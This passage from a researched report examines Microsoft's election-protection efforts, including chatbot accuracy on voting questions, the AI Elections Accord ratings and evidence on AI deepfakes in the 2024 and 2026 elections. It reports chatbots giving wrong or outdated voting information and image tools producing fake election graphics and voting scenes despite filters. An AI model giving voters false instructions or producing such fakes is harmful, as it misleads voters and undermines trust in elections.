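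In an October sample, Copilot's answers to questions about how, when or where to vote were wrong or outdated one time in four. The figure was one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Across all question types, Copilot and Claude together produced three-quarters of the clear errors.

Across the seven products, 13.9% of the answers about voting contained a wrong or outdated fact, but only 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Copilot's rate of these serious mistakes could be higher or lower than that average. The findings were interim, and Gardner planned a final report after the election.

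These results don't show whether Copilot has improved since 2023, because the tests differed. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked about European elections, mostly in German and French, and counted any false statement about candidates, polls or voting, while Gardner's one-in-four figure covers American voting rules. Gardner's figure does show that Microsoft had not solved the problem by the 2026 midterms, even on questions whose answers election offices publish.

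The industry as a whole served Spanish speakers worse than English speakers. Starting in September, the researchers asked four of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. On voting, 32% of the Spanish replies were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the English replies to the same questions.

Recent evidence about Microsoft's image tools is more limited. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, from August 2026, describes a test in which reporters at the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for fake news posts carrying eight false claims, including invented election fraud. Copilot made graphics in the style of Tagesschau, Germany's main television news programme, but always added a small "AI-Generated" label. ChatGPT and Gemini produced fakes without a label, while Meta AI refused to include the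 false claims. Copilot's label is a safeguard against casual misuse, but someone who wanted to deceive people could probably crop it out.

The Brennan Center's larger tests don't show whether Microsoft has fixed Image Creator's weakness on voting scenes. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reported that only one company had made real safety improvements between the spring and October. Ahmed identified the company as OpenAI and did not mention a Microsoft generator.

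### Commercial motives

Microsoft has openly given business reasons for protecting campaigns. US law bars companies from contributing to federal candidates, and a free service can count as a contribution. In 2018 Microsoft asked the Federal Election Commission whether it could give campaigns AccountGuard for free. It argued that the protection made commercial sense because a hacked campaign would damage its brand. The Commission approved the plan in Advisory Opinion 2018-11, accepting that Microsoft was acting for commercial and not political reasons.

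The opinion is weaker evidence of Microsoft's motives than it may look. The company needed a commercial justification to make the offer legal, so it would have stressed one even if its staff cared mainly about democracy.

Microsoft also promotes AI to the campaigns it protects. Its web page for campaign staff, *Navigating campaigns in the era of AI*, includes questions about how AI can make them more productive and how they can innovate with it, alongside questions about deepfakes and data security. Microsoft's free training library has sections called "Introduction to AI" and "Innovating with AI" as well as "Election protection", and directs readers to the Campaign Success Team.

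A critic could infer that the election work is partly a way to win customers, or that Microsoft profits from a technology while advising people on its dangers. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics argued more broadly that companies were promoting language models for profit and leaving users to check the results. They called for binding regulation because they considered voluntary commitments toothless. The web page is consistent with the inference but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show that a campaign bought anything. Campaigns already using AI also do need advice on using it safely.

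Microsoft's defenders can reply that the company has good reason to protect its customers because it needs their trust. This is convincing for AccountGuard, because a hacked mailbox harms both the campaign and Microsoft, and better protection doesn't make the product less useful. It is weaker for Copilot and Bing. When the answer to an election question is uncertain, the safest response is often to refuse or send the voter to an official website, but a chatbot that does this often is less appealing.

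Microsoft has limited what its AI products do around elections in some cases. It blocks images of candidates during election periods, and in 2023 Bing Chat evaded more election questions than it got wrong. But in October 2026 Copilot was still answering questions about how to vote, and a quarter of its answers were wrong or out of date. Gardner argued that AI systems that can't get simple facts right "should not be in the business of providing them."

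## Did voluntary pledges help keep AI from disrupting elections?

AI did little measurable damage to the 2024 elections, but there is no good evidence that the companies' pledges were the reason. Microsoft reported more of its work than most companies that signed the AI Elections Accord. But nobody outside the companies checked those reports, and studies of the fakes that circulated suggest that AI added little to older methods of deception.

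### What the accord covered

Three of the accord's 27 signatories are Microsoft and two companies it owns. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists Microsoft, LinkedIn and the code-sharing site GitHub separately.

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* covers AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake candidates, election officials or other important people in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It doesn't cover written text, so a wrong answer from Copilot about a registration deadline didn't breach the accord. A fake picture of ballots in a dumpster may not have breached it either, since the picture shows no official and gives no voting instructions.

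The signatories made eight commitments, but much of the wording was loose. Several commitments list actions that a company "might" take. An early Brennan Center article said the lack of detail left the public with no idea what the companies would do. It called on them to report, for example, how many moderators and investigators they employed, which languages those people spoke, and how much they spent on public awareness.

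### How Microsoft scored

A year after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had done. The companies had three opportunities to report their progress: in response to a letter from Senator Warner in May 2024, on a progress page on the accord's website that September, and in response to a request from the Brennan Center in December. The reviewers rated each commitment as "met", "partly met" or "not met" based on each report, and used the best of the three ratings as the company's overall rating for that commitment.

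Most companies (85%) gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used the progress page or answered the Brennan Center. On average they addressed 66.4% of the commitments. Microsoft was one of six that responded every time, along with ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, OpenAI and TikTok. The Brennan Center (2025) published these ratings for Microsoft:

| Commitment | Reply to Warner | Progress page | Reply to Brennan Center | Overall |
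|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology such as watermarks and provenance records | Met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Assess AI models for election risks | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Detect deceptive content on platforms | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Respond to it with labels, context and enforcement | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Work with other companies | Met | Met | Partly met | Met |
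| Be transparent with the public | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Engage civil society and experts | Met | Partly met | Met | Met |
| Educate the public | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Most of Microsoft's evidence was work it had already announced, such as Content Credentials, the reporting page and the campaign briefings. In its reply to Warner, Microsoft also described a LinkedIn model that spots AI-generated faces in profile photos, and a new GitHub rule against projects designed to help people make disinformation with synthetic media. In its later reply to the Brennan Center, Microsoft also cited a grant to WITNESS for training journalists and fact-checkers.

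Some of Microsoft's answers were less complete than the ratings suggest. Warner asked how many people were engaging with the company's public education work, and Microsoft gave no figure. He also asked whether it would join a common database of harmful AI content. Microsoft did not say whether it would join, but described existing schemes for sharing digital fingerprints of child abuse and terrorist material, which it said depend on clear shared definitions. It still received a "met" for working with other companies.

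Microsoft lost marks on transparency because it published no reports on the deceptive election content it had removed. Its only overall "not met" rating was for assessing its models. Warner asked nine questions, none of them about model assessment, which may explain why Microsoft left it out of its first reply, although Anthropic volunteered details of its election testing in the same round. The other two omissions are harder to excuse because the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* was meant to cover all eight commitments and the Brennan Center had asked companies to address each one by number.

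Microsoft may still have tested Image Creator for election risks, but the omission was unfortunate because the tool had done poorly on voting scenes in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test.

The good ratings are also weaker evidence than they look. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the reviewers assumed good faith and used no outside information to check what companies told them. The accord didn't provide for an independent audit or set agreed measures of progress. In practice, the ratings show how fully a company described its work. Microsoft's rating for responding to deepfakes fell from "met" in its first report to "not met" in its second because the second didn't discuss its policy, although no one had found that Microsoft had stopped enforcing it.

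Other companies' ratings show the same problem. Amazon (2025) sent the Brennan Center several paragraphs about responsible AI that described tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and other risks but never mentioned elections. On that basis, the reviewers gave Amazon a "met" for assessing election risks. LinkedIn received five overall ratings of "not met", partly because the reviewers counted only the passages in Microsoft's replies that named LinkedIn.

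### What happened after 2024

In his May 2024 letter, Warner wrote that the accord's impact would depend on the "efficacy – and durability" of what the companies did (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024). At least one part of Microsoft's work didn't last. TrueMedia, the nonprofit whose detection tools Microsoft had cited in all its main answers about spotting deepfakes, closed on 14 January 2025, before the Brennan Center published its review. TrueMedia released its technology as open source.

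The accord seems to have lapsed. Its title refers only to the 2024 elections, and its progress page stops in September of that year. In June 2026, 24 civil rights and voting groups sent technology executives an open letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), asking them to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord for future elections. The request suggests that the companies had not already renewed it, but doesn't prove it.

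The groups also wanted public reports, before and after the November vote, on the election problems each company found and what it did about them. They asked that chatbots send people to election offices instead of answering questions about how to vote. Copilot was still answering such questions in October.

Senator Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies in March, including Microsoft, with recommendations on deepfakes and manipulated media, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). He wanted AI companies to share their detection methods and set up channels for journalists to check suspicious media quickly. In May, a Republican and a Democrat in the House wrote to Microsoft and six other companies to ask about political bias, misinformation and sources in their language models, according to the Office of Congressman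 Mike Lawler's *Lawler, Gottheimer Press for Accountability From AI Companies Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). Their questions concerned the models' written answers, which the 2024 accord had not covered.

Criticism had sharpened by October, when Warner and three other senior Democrats wrote to technology companies, urging them to strengthen their election work in the last days before the midterms rather than cut it (DiMolfetta, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*, 2026). Warner told reporters he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 companies, probably the same one. "They have hugely failed at this," he said of their promise to remove or clearly label AI election fakes (Belmore, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*, 2026). Warner, who was running for re-election, was criticizing the whole industry. His remark isn't evidence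 that Microsoft in particular had cut back, although its election staff was small by then.

### Calls for laws and complaints of censorship

Some critics thought from the start that a pledge without penalties was worth very little. The media advocacy group Free Press called it "more empty promises" on the day of the signing, in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024). Warner has been less dismissive. Congress had provided nothing better by March 2026, when he called voluntary efforts "no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation" but also some of the only meaningful protection available before the midterms.

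Microsoft has also asked for laws. Besides supporting the bill against deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates, Smith proposed in July 2024 that Congress create a "deepfake fraud statute" and require AI companies to label synthetic content with provenance tools. This is a fair reply to the charge that Microsoft used the accord to avoid regulation, but it doesn't address the Brennan Center's main complaint. A fraud law would punish people who make fakes, and a labelling law would impose a duty on companies like Microsoft, but neither would let outsiders check how well a company enforces its own election rules. The Brennan Center wanted signatories of any future accord to pay into a common fund for independent audits, with a board of outside experts in charge.

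Conservative critics worry instead that companies such as Microsoft already do too much to police speech. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, a Republican on the Federal Communications Commission who became its chairman two months later, wrote to the heads of Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple and Meta. He accused the companies of taking part in a "censorship cartel" and asked about their work with NewsGuard. Advertisers use NewsGuard's ratings of news sites to decide where to spend money, so a low rating can cost a site income. NewsGuard replied that it applies the same published criteria to outlets of every political leaning, and that its ratings are protected speech.

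Users can still read a page that has been rated in Microsoft's Edge browser, so "censorship" is a strong word, but the concern about advertising is reasonable. The objection is weaker against TrueMedia, which gave users an opinion on whether a file was fake but couldn't take anything down. Microsoft can remove content from LinkedIn and its other services, but it hasn't published what it removed. As a result, people who suspect political bias can't test their suspicion, and the Brennan Center couldn't test whether the rules were working. A list of removals with reasons would help them both.

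### How much AI disrupted the 2024 elections

Hardly anyone who has studied the 2024 elections thinks that deepfakes decided a major one. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that any had. Warner mentioned Russian fakes about a vice-presidential candidate and the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, and concluded that these had largely failed to affect the elections. The robocalls went out in January 2024, a month before the accord, so they aren't evidence of whether it worked.

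Researchers who counted uses of AI in elections relied on quite different samples. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world, collected by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For the deceptive ones, they estimated that similar content would usually have been cheap to make without AI. Their study is good evidence about how people used AI, but it covers only cases that came to WIRED's attention and didn't measure what viewers believed.

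The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, identified 16 cases of viral AI-generated content in the British general election of July 2024 and 11 in that summer's European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no sign that they had changed a result, but warned that confusion over what was real could damage trust.

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, looked more widely and recorded 215 incidents involving generative AI in 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. About 80% of the countries had at least one, and the panel judged that AI had played a harmful role in 69% of the incidents. This doesn't contradict the smaller counts, because the panel included incidents that never went viral, and an incident can be harmful without swaying many voters. But it does show that a small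 number of viral cases doesn't mean AI was little used.

Microsoft's own analysts were fairly sceptical about AI's importance. In August 2024 the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center reported that nearly all the foreign groups it followed had tried AI-generated content, but many had returned to methods that had worked before, such as simple edits, real footage with a false description, and trusted logos on false stories. The analysts had unusually good access to the evidence, but they were giving a judgment rather than a count, and they gave it three months before the American vote.

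### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The calm of 2024 may be a poor guide to 2026. In November 2026, Nieman Lab, a journalism research centre at Harvard, reported on a count that put political groups' spending on promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms at $187 million, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The figure includes ads whether or not they deceive, so an ad that uses AI in place of stock footage counts as much as one that makes an opponent appear to say something they never said.

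Warner's office complained in March that the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate, had released ads with AI videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate. The 2024 measures were poorly suited to this kind of use. Microsoft had mainly treated campaigns as likely victims of deepfakes and gave them training and signing tools, but a campaign that openly publishes a fake of its opponent has no need to hide where it came from.

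Foreign deception also continued. The false video about James Talarico probably drew enough views that it would have made any list of viral cases in 2024. Neither the spending total nor the view count measures how many people changed their vote or stayed home.

### Why there was less disruption than people feared

Some evidence suggests that the companies' safeguards worked. Image Creator blocked every prompt about Biden or Trump in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, so Microsoft's filters must have stopped some casual forgers. But the fact that the companies promised protection and the feared disaster didn't come doesn't prove that their safeguards prevented it.

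But the safeguards had wide gaps. The same tool produced most of the fake voting scenes the testers asked for, Midjourney never signed the accord, and anyone with some skill could run an open-source model with no filter at all. If filters were the main thing holding forgers back, many more fakes should have come through these gaps. Records of blocked requests and a study of which tools produced the known fakes would help to test this. The case for the safeguards would be much stronger if Microsoft had refused large numbers of deceptive requests and most of the fakes that spread had come from tools without filters.

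Another explanation is that people overestimated the threat. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates suggest this, as does foreign groups' return to older tricks. A forger who can mislead people with an old photograph and a false caption gains little from a deepfake. If this explanation is right, AI fakes should have been uncommon even among people with unrestricted tools, and experiments should show that deepfakes persuade voters no better than cruder fakes. But the explanation depends on the technology of 2024, and AI video is now far more convincing and cheaper to make.

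Researchers may also have missed much of the harm, because they mostly counted public posts that someone had noticed. They could easily have overlooked a cloned voice in a private WhatsApp group, a fake about a county clerk, or a gradual loss of trust in real recordings. To find such effects, they would need data from the platforms and surveys of the same voters before and after they see a fake. The Brennan Center makes a version of this argument when it warns against judging AI only by its immediately measurable effects. The argument is reasonable, but it isn't proof that the harm occurred.

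The evidence from 2024 best fits the explanation that the threat was overestimated, though AI probably also did some harm that went unmeasured. The pledges probably made a modest difference by making fakes of famous candidates harder to produce with popular tools. Microsoft could help show how large that difference was by publishing how many requests for pictures of candidates its generators refused in 2024 and how many reports it received through its election page.
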